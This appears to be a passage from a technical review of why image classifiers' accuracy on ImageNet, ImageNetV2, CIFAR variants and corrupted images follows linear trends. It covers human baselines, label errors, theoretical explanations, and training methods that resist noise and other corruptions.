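The table gives the study's multi-label accuracy in percent. An answer counts as correct if it names anything in the image that belongs to one of the 1,000 classes. FixRes and AdvProp were among the best models at the time, and FixRes was trained on about a billion Instagram images as well as ImageNet.

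| Participant | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Human A | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| Human C | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Human D | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| Human E | 97.3 | 96.5 |

Each person's accuracy differed by at most one point between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while every model in the study lost between five and eight points. Human A did worse than FixRes on ImageNet but better on ImageNetV2, so high accuracy on the original set does not explain why the humans' accuracy stayed nearly the same.

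Shankar and colleagues conclude that the drop is a real weakness of the models, since a classifier can clearly be equally accurate on both sets. This is compatible with the findings of Engstrom and colleagues, because the new images can be harder for crowd workers without being harder for experts. A crowd worker who scans 48 small images may pass over an awkward photograph that a trained person would recognise after half a minute. Shankar and colleagues could also have missed a slight drop in human accuracy, because with 1,000 images per set, the gap between one person's scores on the two sets is uncertain by about two points.

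People no longer have the highest scores on the original set. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) compared two newer models with Human E after correcting some of the labels. The models reached 97.8% and 98.6% on the 1,000 ImageNet images, and Human E reached 97.4%. Human E remained slightly ahead on the object classes, with 99.0% against 98.8% for the better model. The comparison did not include ImageNetV2, so it doesn't show whether the newer models had also become as stable as people.

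### Wrong and missing labels

As with CIFAR-10.2, some of the models' apparent mistakes are problems with the labels. An ImageNet label can be wrong, or it can name only one of several objects in the picture. If a photograph labelled "desk" also shows a keyboard, a model that answers "keyboard" gets no credit under top-1 scoring. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that models have much lower top-1 accuracy on ImageNet images with several objects, but the difference almost disappears if any of the objects counts as a correct answer.

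This could explain part of the drop if such images are more common in ImageNetV2. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* that it explains most of the drop. They found that about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label, compared with about 16% in ImageNet. Under top-1 scoring, the 315 models they tested lost between 6 and 14 points on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted as correct, the models lost between 0 and 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one point.

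But the ImageNet labels came from an earlier team, while those for ImageNetV2 came from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). If the later project accepted more labels per image, that would have raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 and made the gap look smaller. Some evidence supports this. Anzaku and colleagues mention that Shankar's team, which labelled samples of both sets, found several valid labels on 30.0% of the ImageNet images and 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 images, a much smaller difference than 16% against 48%. With labels from a single team, the models still lost five to eight points. Missing labels probably account for part of the top-1 drop, but not for nearly all of it.

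Wrong labels are common in both sets. Vasudevan and colleagues had five experts review all 676 apparent mistakes that a large model made on 20,000 ImageNet images. About 44% turned out to be correct, unclear or due to a faulty label. They then reviewed 100 of the same model's errors on ImageNetV2, and 47 were either correct answers or had problematic labels. The difference could easily be due to chance. If the same share of errors is false on both sets, correcting them would shrink the gap in percentage points but leave the ratio of the two error rates unchanged, so the model would still make more mistakes on ImageNetV2.

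Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough check of the original labels in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators, helped by AI models, relabelled the entire validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A model that always named an object in the picture could therefore match only about 88% of the original labels. Vasudevan's two models scored 89.5% and 90.9% in top-1 accuracy, so they must have reproduced some of the wrong labels. At this level, a model may score higher on ImageNet partly because it has learned the dataset's labelling mistakes.

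Images that every model gets wrong are especially likely to have wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet and found that 61% of the ImageNet images they all got wrong were mislabeled, compared with 67% in ImageNetV2. Such images lower every model's score equally, so they can shift the trend line without scattering the models around it.

A different scoring rule could still change the order of the models. Shankar and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear relationship between top-1 and multi-label accuracy on ImageNet across 72 models. On ImageNetV2, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions* reports an R² of only 0.76 between top-1 accuracy and accuracy when any valid label counts. The two studies used different models and labels, so the images may not explain the difference. But a trend line fitted to top-1 scores should not be used to forecast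 multi-label scores.

### Small gains among self-supervised models

New training methods often improve on earlier ones by only about one point on ImageNet. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such small gains carry over to similar test sets. The "lottery" is the idea that a method can rank first because of the choice of benchmark. The paper compares twelve self-supervised methods, in which a network first learns from images without labels. All twelve use a ResNet-50 with a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels.

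Accuracy on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNet. The three best methods on ImageNet (DINO, SwAV and MoCo) were also the three best on ImageNetV2, in the same order. Some others changed places. Barlow Twins, for instance, fell from fourth to seventh, but it was only 0.2 points behind the method in fourth place, less than the standard error of about 0.5 points for a single accuracy on this test set.

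A straight line through the twelve published results comes within about half a point of every method except SimCLR, which scores 1.1 points below it. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted in 2019 is slightly less accurate, and its forecasts are about one point too high on average. It predicts 63.2% for DINO, which scored 61.4%. A forecaster who needs more precision can fit a new line to models of the same kind.

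The ranking changed much more on test sets that were not reproductions. ImageNet-Rendition contains art, toys and other depictions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy was only about 0.6 on both. DINO fell from first place to seventh on the renditions and eighth on the sketches, while MoCo rose from third to first on both. MoCo led DINO by 5.5 points on the renditions, although it was 0.7 points behind on ImageNet.

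## Why models fall on a line, and why Gaussian noise breaks it

Older theory of learning under distribution shift does not predict a trend line. Its guarantees have the form

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ distance between the two distributions,

which only confines classifiers to a band around the diagonal. As Miller and colleagues point out, such a bound makes OOD accuracy predictable only if the band is so narrow that the two accuracies are nearly equal. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, most classifiers are well below the diagonal and still predictable.

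Three later explanations allow for this, one based on image difficulty, one on the mistakes that classifiers share, and one on the geometry of the shift. Each needs an assumption that Gaussian noise seems to violate.

### One skill and one difficulty

In the model of Recht and colleagues, each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s, both single numbers. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), which is 1/2 when skill equals difficulty. The difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

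A classifier's accuracy is the average of Φ(s − τ) over the images. Φ(s − τ) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z falls below s − τ, which is the same as Z + τ falling below s. Since Z + τ is normal with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, the accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Now take two test sets, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If z₁ is the probit of a classifier's accuracy on the first, its skill must be s = μ₁ + z₁√(σ₁² + 1). Putting this into the formula for the second test set gives

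z₂ = u · z₁ + v, with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

Classifiers of every skill level lie on this line. A wider spread of difficulties makes the line flatter, and a higher average difficulty lowers it.

The formulas can also be used to estimate the difficulty of the new images from a fitted line. For ImageNetV2, Baek and colleagues fitted a slope of 0.946 and an offset of −0.309. If the original difficulties have a spread of 1, then √(σ₂² + 1) = √2 / 0.946 = 1.495, so the new spread is 1.11 and the average difficulty is 0.309 × 1.495 = 0.46 higher. A ResNet-152, with 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, would have an 87% chance of correctly classifying an original image of average difficulty and a 74% chance for a new image of average difficulty. Its predicted accuracy over all the new images is 66.7%, compared with a measured 67.0%.

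The assumed spread of 1 is arbitrary, because the line has only two parameters and the difficulty model has three unknowns. An original spread of 2 fits equally well, with a new spread of 2.14 and an average difficulty 0.73 higher. In both cases, the new images are harder on average and vary slightly more in difficulty.

The table repeats the calculation for other lines that Baek and colleagues fitted, again with an original spread of 1.

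| Shifted test set | Slope | Offset | New spread | Rise in average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 1.37 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | −0.287 | 1.55 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | 1.56 | 0.54 |

Fog has almost the same line as CIFAR-10.1, and snow almost the same as CIFAR-10.2. A classifier with 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should score 84.8% on CIFAR-10.1 and 84.2% on the fog images. We therefore can't tell from the slope and offset whether the images are new photographs or digitally altered old ones.

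Part of the rise in difficulty suggested by the CIFAR offsets may only reflect the 10% floor from random guessing, which the difficulty model leaves out. Guessing gets 10% on both the original and the new test, and a line through that point must have an offset of −1.28 × (1 − slope). That is −0.20 for CIFAR-10.1 and −0.30 for CIFAR-10.2, close to the fitted values.

Recht and colleagues offer their model as a guide for experiments, not as the true explanation. Miller and colleagues object that nobody knows what "difficulty" corresponds to in real images. The three versions of ImageNetV2 fit the model well, because changing the selection frequency moved the line without scattering the classifiers around it, as a change in average difficulty would. But we still don't know why images that fewer workers select are harder for classifiers. Recht and colleagues suggest small objects, unusual poses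 and effects such as sepia, but they don't test these ideas.

The most important assumption is that each classifier has only one skill. Suppose a shifted test also depends on a second skill, such as tolerance of noise, that is unrelated to the first. Differences in the second skill scatter the points above and below the line, and R² becomes the share of the variation that comes from the first. An R² of 0.44 under Gaussian noise would mean that the standard deviation of the second skill among classifiers is 1.13 times that of the first. On ImageNetV2, where R² is 0.996, the ratio is 0.06.

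Hospitals stain tissue slides differently, so on slides from a new hospital, a second skill might be coping with unfamiliar stains. R² there was only 0.40. When Miller and colleagues retrained the classifiers with random colour changes that imitated the staining differences, R² rose to 0.77. Averaging each classifier over ten training runs as well raised it to 0.95, although averaging alone had made no difference. Probably the classifiers had differed in this skill and the retraining made them more alike. But the retraining also gave them all high ID accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether weak classifiers would follow the same line.

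If there is only one skill, a larger network should do better on shifted images only because its general accuracy is higher. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that shifts images by gradually increasing amounts, tested this on DeiT3, a family of image classifiers. The larger networks were more accurate on the shifted images. But after controlling for ID accuracy, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.36, so the larger networks did slightly worse than their ID accuracy predicted. The benefit of size did come through general accuracy, but a single skill would have given a correlation near zero.

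### Classifiers that share their mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the line without assuming normal distributions or a difficulty for each image. They start by observing that classifiers tend to be right and wrong on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would imply. If two classifiers with accuracies of 70% and 80% made mistakes independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the images. On ImageNet, this overlap is typically about 25 percentage points higher than it would be if mistakes were independent.

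Mania and Sra's first condition is that a weaker classifier is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. If the two classifiers in the example made errors independently, this would happen on 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of the images. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, it happened on less than 9% of the images for every pair, and on less than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. Mania and Sra call a set of classifiers "ordered" if it never happens.

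Three ordered classifiers with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% show why order helps. The middle one gets every image right that the weakest does, plus another 10% of the test set. The strongest adds a further 10%. If each of these two groups makes up 12% of a new test set instead, and the classifiers are still ordered there, both gaps in accuracy grow from 10 points to 12, so the three classifiers lie on a line with a slope of 1.2. The middle classifier leaves the line only if the two groups grow or shrink by different factors.

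The second condition limits such differences. For any three classifiers, an image can produce eight patterns of right and wrong answers. Mania and Sra ignore the two in which all three are right or all three are wrong, because changes in these move all three points up or down together. For each of the other six, let P be its probability on the original test and Q its probability on the new one. The condition is

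(1 − δ₁)P − ν₁ ≤ Q ≤ (1 + δ₂)P + ν₂,

where δ₁ and δ₂ limit the proportional change and ν₁ and ν₂ are small allowances. Let A₁ ≤ A₂ ≤ A₃ be the original accuracies of three ordered classifiers, and draw a line through the weakest and the strongest. The middle classifier's distance from this line is then at most

(δ₁ + δ₂) · (A₃ − A₂)(A₂ − A₁) / (A₃ − A₁) + max(ν₁, ν₂) + (1 + m)ν₂,

where m is the larger of the two gaps between neighbouring accuracies, divided by A₃ − A₁.

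Mania and Sra measured all the patterns for their 66 classifiers on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The condition holds with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. For accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the bound is 0.69 × 0.05 + 0.008 + 1.5 × 0.008 = 0.055, or 5.5 points. Shifting the line towards the middle classifier halves the largest error. The bound rises from 5.5 to 8.4 points if the weaker classifier may be right and the stronger wrong on up to 5% of the images.

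Neither condition is enough alone. Three ordered classifiers with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on the original test could score 50%, 90% and 90% on a new one, which puts the middle classifier 20 points above the line through the other two. If the three made mistakes independently, a shift no larger than the one measured for ImageNetV2 could give accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle classifier 16 points below the line.

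These two conditions are easier to check than those of the difficulty model, because anyone can see which images each classifier gets right. But the bound is too loose to explain how well the line fits. For ordered classifiers with accuracies between 21% and 83%, the range on ImageNet, it allows deviations of about 11 points from a single line. The largest deviation Mania and Sra found was 4.4 points with raw accuracies and 1.0 point on the probit scale.

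The guarantee is weaker still for CIFAR-10.1, where the condition requires δ₂ = 1.7 and ν₂ = 0.02. A classifier halfway between two others with 85% and 95% accuracy could then be nine percentage points off the line. Mania and Sra note that the large δ₂ is needed only for patterns that occur on at most 3% of the original images, and that their argument can still hold despite some violations of the condition. But the theory gives little reason to expect a line as tight as CIFAR-10.1's, which is one of the tightest known.

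Their results also cast doubt on whether the probit scale has any deep meaning. A probit line fits the 66 classifiers with an R² of 0.998, but a two-segment linear fit in raw accuracy reaches 0.997. Mania and Sra suggest that the probit scale may work well by luck, because the classifiers lie close to the limits allowed by the bounds in the paper.

### A shift in a random direction

Miller and colleagues derive the line from a simple artificial two-class problem. Each input x is a list of d numbers. Inputs from one class scatter around a centre c, and inputs from the other around −c, with variance σ² in every direction. In the shifted data, the centre c becomes αc + βΔ and the standard deviation becomes γσ. α is the share of the original class difference that remains, Δ is a random vector of length 1, β is the distance the centre moves along Δ, and γ is the factor by which the scatter grows.

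A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and chooses the class by the sign of θ·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. For the first class, θ·x is normal with mean θ·c and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The classifier's ID accuracy is therefore Φ(θ·c / (‖θ‖σ)). Replacing the centre and the standard deviation with their shifted values gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

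The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. It has no offset because random guessing scores 50% with two classes, which is 0 in probits. The second term differs between classifiers, since it depends on how far their weights point in the direction of the shift. In a space with many dimensions, however, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand. With probability at least 1 − ε, the size of the second term is at most

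(β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/ε) / d).

Their simulation uses d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.032. The slope is 0.7, and with 95% probability the deviation from the line is at most 0.14 probits. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy should therefore score 81.5% on the shifted data, plus or minus about four points. With 1,000 dimensions, this bound would be ten times larger and the theorem would be of little use.

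The guarantee also extends to N classifiers at once if 2N/ε replaces 2/ε, and the limit for 1,060 classifiers together is still only 0.23. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests also followed the line in the simulation.

Miller and colleagues name three ways to break this result. The first is a shift chosen with knowledge of the classifiers, which they simulated by moving the data slightly against the weights of one classifier, with θ·Δ/‖θ‖ = −0.03. By the formula above, this lowers that classifier's accuracy by 0.47 probits, so with 90% ID accuracy it would score 66% instead of 81.5%.

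Adversarial examples show this in practice. Under one common attack, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks get at most 10% of images right, while a network trained to resist it can get about 65% right and still reach 91% accuracy on normal images. CIFAR-10.1 avoided this problem because no classifier was run until the new set was complete.

The second departure comes from training data that contain information about the shift. Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 examples from a distribution close to the shifted one to the training data. This raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy, and the models trained with each amount of extra data fell roughly on their own line. Pretraining on a broad collection of images could have a similar effect.

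The third departure is a change in covariance, which describes how much the data vary in each direction and how those variations are correlated. Gaussian noise is a departure of this kind.

### What isotropic noise does to the covariance

Suppose the original data vary more in some directions than in others. Their covariance is then a matrix Σ, and the variance of a classifier's output θ·x within a class is θᵀΣθ. Isotropic noise with variance n² adds n²‖θ‖² to it. The class centres stay where they were, so

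Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) / Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = 1 / √(1 + n²‖θ‖² / θᵀΣθ).

All classifiers would lie on one line only if this ratio were the same for every θ, which requires the original data to vary equally in all directions.

In another of their simulations, most directions have a variance of 1/2 and a few have a variance of 1/200, and the noise adds 1/8 to the variance of each. The ratio is 1/√1.25 = 0.89 for a classifier that uses only the high-variance directions and 1/√26 = 0.20 for one that uses only the low-variance directions. If both have 90% accuracy on the original data, the first will score 87% on the noisy data and the second 60%.

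Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so photographs differ greatly in their broad patterns of light and colour and much less in their fine detail. Noise that is equally strong in every direction barely affects the broad patterns but can obscure the fine detail. Two classifiers with equal ID accuracy may depend on that detail to different degrees.

Some results in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) support this. The versions of a wide residual network tested on CIFAR-10-C included a low-pass version, which favours broad patterns, and a high-pass version, which favours fine detail. The table gives their accuracy in percent, averaged over five severities.

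| Version of the network | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.7 | 54.3 | 72.7 |
| Low-pass | 74.5 | 60.0 | 89.3 |
| High-pass | 53.7 | 36.2 | 64.5 |

The high-pass network did worst under both kinds of noise, scoring about 21 to 24 points below the low-pass one. These networks are more extreme than the models usually used to fit a trend line, but they show how strongly accuracy under noise can depend on the patterns a network uses. Training also matters, since the same architecture reached 92.3% on shot noise after training on images with Gaussian noise.

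Noise also violates Mania and Sra's second condition. In the range that Kim and colleagues reported, two classifiers can each have at least 92% ID accuracy while the first scores 50% under noise and the second 10%. The second classifier is wrong on at most 8% of the original images, so the first can be right and the second wrong on no more than 8% of them. On the noisy images, that share must be at least 40%. This is at least a fivefold increase, whereas the largest proportional increase that Mania and Sra needed to allow for on ImageNetV2 was 38%.

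Miller and colleagues tested the covariance explanation. If the covariance of the added noise is proportional to that of the data, Σ becomes (1 + k)Σ for some number k. The ratio of the probits is then 1/√(1 + k) for every classifier, and the linear trend should return. They added noise with the covariance of CIFAR-10 to the test images, at a magnitude similar to that of the isotropic noise. For the same classifiers, R² was 0.93, compared with 0.44 under isotropic noise.

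This is good evidence for the theory, which predicted the result of a new experiment, but it isn't conclusive. The fitted line leaves 7% of the variation unexplained, compared with 0.5% on CIFAR-10.1. The matched noise also differs from isotropic noise in a simpler way, because most of its strength is in broad patterns and fine detail stays almost clean. That alone might make the classifiers behave more alike, even if the covariances didn't match exactly. Testing noise that leaves fine detail almost clean but doesn't match CIFAR-10's covariance could distinguish between the two explanations.

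The clean lines for some other corruptions partly fit this explanation. Fog adds a smooth, large-scale pattern, so it resembles the matched noise more than the isotropic kind, and its R² is 0.990. Brightening an image moves all its pixel values in the same direction and should change the covariance even less, yet its R² is only 0.940. Some of the gap may arise because fog was tested on 790 classifiers and brightness on 519, but covariance alone doesn't predict which corruption will have the tighter line. Miller and colleagues say that an ideal theory would explain exactly what separates fog and CIFAR-10.2 from Gaussian noise, and that theirs does not.

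The explanation suggests a remedy, which is to bring the statistics of the network's representations of noisy images back towards those of clean images. Some test-time adaptation methods do this.

### Why the same corruptions are more linear on ImageNet

Miller and colleagues also plotted neural networks on ImageNet-C. They write in the main text that every corruption gave a more linear trend there than on CIFAR-10-C, but in the appendix they say this only of many corruptions. They also note that some ImageNet-C corruptions still show substantial scatter. They leave explaining the difference between the two datasets to future work.

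One possible cause is the file format. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that the ImageNet-C images were released as JPEG files, whereas saving the CIFAR-10 versions added no further distortion. JPEG compression discards some fine detail, including part of any added noise, so the noise that reaches an ImageNet classifier is no longer isotropic. This could bring the classifiers closer together, but it would not explain why corruptions with little fine detail also gave straighter lines.

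Image size could matter too. An object in an ImageNet photograph usually covers far more pixels than one in a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image, so a classifier can average out more of the noise. The collections of classifiers also differ, and R² depends on which classifiers are included. It would be fairly easy to test the effects of compression and image size by saving the same corrupted ImageNet images with and without compression, then shrinking them to 32 by 32 pixels.

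### Later theory

LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, prove a similar result for linear classifiers trained with ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights. The inputs are normally distributed, and their covariance changes between training and test. As the numbers of dimensions and training examples grow together, two classifiers with the same ID error end up with the same OOD error, even if they differ in the amount of training data, the strength of the penalty, the loss function or the noise in the training labels.

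If the shifted data vary only in directions that the training data also covered, the relation is

ln tan(π · OOD error) = ln tan(π · ID error) + k,

where k is the same for every classifier. This is a straight line on a scale very close to the probit one. After suitable rescaling, the two curves differ by at most one percentage point. If the shifted data also vary in new directions, even a classifier with no ID error will make some mistakes. With the values in one of their simulations, its OOD error would be about 11%.

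LeJeune and colleagues suggest that reproduced test sets contain no new directions and only change how much the data vary along the existing ones. The CIFAR-10.1 results are consistent with this. With k = 0.92 for all seven classifiers in the earlier table, the formula gives their version 4 accuracies to within about 1.6 points. This is only a rough check because the formula applies to two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten.

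The theory does less well across different kinds of classifier. It predicts a separate curve for each set of features, and LeJeune and colleagues found separate curves when they trained several networks on one set of handwritten digits and tested them on another. A ResNet-50 did not fit its predicted curve well. On CIFAR-10.2, however, random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and neural networks all fall on one line, although they use very different features.

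The result also depends on the performance metric and the training penalty. Accuracy follows a single curve, but the logistic and hinge losses, two common training objectives, do not. LeJeune and colleagues therefore advise against using validation loss to choose a model that should perform well on shifted data. Replacing the ridge penalty with certain others also breaks the relation for some shifts. For regression, *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) found an exact linear relation between ID and OOD squared error in a similar high-dimensional setting.

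A line can even slope downward. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data, combined with many irrelevant "nuisance" features, can make classifiers with higher ID accuracy do worse on shifted data. They also prove a lower bound on the OOD error of linear classifiers under such conditions. Noisy labels alone can't cause this, because ImageNet's validation set contains many wrong labels and its training labels probably contain errors too, yet ImageNetV2 still has an almost perfect line with a positive slope. The shift must also affect the irrelevant features that classifiers use to fit the noise.

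### Why reproductions are so regular

None of these theories can predict from the images alone whether a new test set will produce a line. Miller and colleagues admit this about both their own model and the difficulty model, and propose classifying shifts by how they are created.

How a test set is reproduced plausibly explains its regularity. The new images come from much the same source as the originals, and people choose which ones to keep, so the reproduction mostly changes the proportions of the kinds of image already in the original test. If no kind becomes more than 1.4 times as common, neither can any pattern of right and wrong answers. The upper limit in the second condition of Mania and Sra then holds automatically, and a similar argument applies to the lower limit. Adding noise creates images that hardly ever occur in the original data, so there is no such limit.

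But fog also creates images that are rare in CIFAR-10, and it gives a tight line. A change in proportions may therefore be one way to get a line, but it can't be the only one. It also produces a line only if classifiers share their mistakes, and why they do is unknown. Mania and Sra ask whether the cause is the training data, the types of classifier or something else.

A reproduction also needs enough independent images to show a linear trend. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this using the airplane and cat classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They kept only some of the images in each class and added altered copies to bring each test set back up to 10,000. With one or two originals per class, the fit was very poor. R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of distinct images grew into the hundreds. Repetition in the training data weakened the fit far less, with an R² of 0.89 for only two distinct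 images per class. The tissue-slide test may have the same problem, since its 85,054 OOD images come from ten slides.

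## Models trained to resist corruptions, tested on ImageNetV2

Training a classifier on damaged images can make it much better at recognising them, but its accuracy on ImageNetV2 is usually about what the ordinary trend line predicts. Taori and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on images with Gaussian noise, altered contrast, motion blur or JPEG compression. Its average accuracy over all their corruptions was 51.8%, against 42.1% for the same network with ordinary training. On ImageNetV2, its accuracy was within 0.1 points of the line. Because it had lost 3.4 points on ImageNet, its accuracy on ImageNetV2 was about three points lower than the ordinary network's.

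The trend line therefore holds for such models, and only the forecast of an extra gain fails.

### Correlations across 204 models

Taori and colleagues' collection includes 78 standard models, trained only on ImageNet without specifically targeting robustness. Another 86 had some robustness training or a modified architecture, and 30 were trained on much more data. These counts total 194, not 204. The 213 test conditions include 38 corruption types, most of them at five severities, as well as adversarial attacks, artistically restyled images and several sets of unmodified photographs.

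For each shifted test, the researchers fitted the line to the standard models alone, because including the robust models would have moved the line towards them and understated their advantage. They used the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy p, which straightens the trend much as the probit scale does. They then calculated every other model's effective robustness.

This gives every non-standard model one value for each corruption and one for ImageNetV2. If resisting a corruption helped on ImageNetV2, models with a high value for that corruption would tend to have a high value for ImageNetV2 too. The table shows some of the correlations, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means none. "Files" means the published ImageNet-C images, and "direct" means the researchers applied the corruption themselves without saving the result as a JPEG.

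| Synthetic shift | Correlation with ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| Brightness (files) | 0.56 |
| Saturation (files) | 0.55 |
| Gaussian blur (files) | 0.41 |
| Brightness (direct) | 0.34 |
| Restyled images | 0.32 |
| Fog (files) | 0.28 |
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 |
| Gaussian noise (files) | 0.08 |
| Gaussian noise (direct) | −0.01 |
| Average of four adversarial attacks | −0.04 |
| Impulse noise (direct) | −0.06 |

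A correlation of 0.25 means that effective robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Brightness, the most predictive corruption, accounts for only 31%, and much less when the researchers applied the brightness change directly.

Training a ResNet-50 on brightened images or on images with altered saturation made no noticeable difference to its distance from the ImageNetV2 line. The network was 0.28 points below the line when trained on brightened images and 0.27 points below it when trained on altered saturation, compared with 0.36 points for the ordinary network. The brightness correlation may instead come partly from the models trained on more data, which might cope well with unusual lighting and also do slightly better on ImageNetV2.

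Sampling noise can also produce low correlations, even if a small real effect exists. Most of the models are within about a point of the ImageNetV2 line, and the standard error of a single accuracy on 10,000 images is about half a point. The size of the gains is better evidence than the correlations. AugMix trains a network on random mixtures of simple image operations, and DeepAugment passes training images through a second network whose internal workings have been randomly distorted. A ResNet-50 trained with both was 14.2 points above the line for ImageNet-C and 0.08 points below the line for ImageNetV2.

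A few networks trained on a single corruption rose more than a point above the ImageNetV2 line, but they lost a lot of accuracy. The one trained on motion blur was 1.5 points above the line, but its ImageNet accuracy was only 67.5%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. On ImageNetV2 it was still seven or eight points less accurate than the ordinary network. The main exception was training on much more data, which in the best case put a model about two points above the line.

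### The same network with different training

The 204 models differ in architecture as well as training, which makes the effect of training harder to isolate. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, avoided this problem by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet images. They also prepared the test images the same way for every network. They mainly asked whether biases such as reliance on texture explain a network's robustness, but their accuracy results also allow a direct check of the trend line.

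The last column below applies the probit line that Baek and colleagues fitted to other models. All figures are percentages.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNetV2 | Line's forecast for ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 41.1 | 63.1 | 64.2 |
| A3, a newer training recipe | 77.6 | 41.0 | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 64.8 |
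| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 59.5 | 63.7 | 63.8 |
| Restyled images only | 60.2 | 39.8 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| Adversarial, strength 4 | 63.9 | 33.7 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| Adversarial, strength 8 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 41.9 | 42.0 |

A3 and AugMix make the clearest comparison. The two networks are almost equally accurate on ImageNet and differ by 9.7 points on ImageNet-C, yet they are only 0.4 points apart on ImageNetV2. Their ImageNet accuracy alone was enough to predict this near-tie, while someone who also considered the ImageNet-C results might have expected a clear win for AugMix.

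Combining DeepAugment with AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 18.4 points over ordinary training. On ImageNetV2 the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from sampling error. All eight networks are within 1.2 points of the accuracy predicted by the linear trend, and the network with ordinary training is further from its prediction than most of those trained to resist corruptions.

For the adversarially trained networks, strength is the largest change allowed to any pixel value during training, out of 255. Under a mild attack, the strength-4 network classified 61% of images correctly, compared with 18% for the ordinary network. Despite this advantage, it also fell on the ImageNetV2 line, far to the left of the ordinary network because its ImageNet accuracy was lower. Recht and colleagues had found the same for their adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10.1.

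### Why the gain does not carry over

A likely explanation is that training against a corruption removes a kind of error that is rare on reproduced test sets. Some ImageNetV2 photographs are blurred or grainy, but so are some of the original ImageNet photographs.

A small calculation shows how little benefit to expect. Suppose the training raises accuracy by g points on images with a certain fault and changes nothing else. If a share q of the original images and a share q′ of the new ones have this fault, accuracy rises by q·g points on the original test and q′·g on the new one. The raw ImageNetV2 line has a slope of 1.11, so it already predicts a gain of 1.11·q·g on the new test. The increase in effective robustness is therefore

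(q′ − 1.11q) · g.

With g = 18 and invented shares of q = 2% and q′ = 3%, accuracy on ImageNetV2 would rise by 0.54 points. The line would predict 0.40 points of that rise, leaving an effective robustness of 0.14 points. To reach a full point with the same g, q′ would have to exceed 1.11q by about 5.6 percentage points, so the fault would have to be much more common in the new images than in the original ones.

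The gains carry over poorly even from one corruption to another. Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on individual corruptions and found that, with some exceptions, each network resisted only the corruption it had been trained on. The network trained on saturation changes lost 1 point when the colours changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. On neighbouring video frames, which a classifier should label consistently, it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary network.

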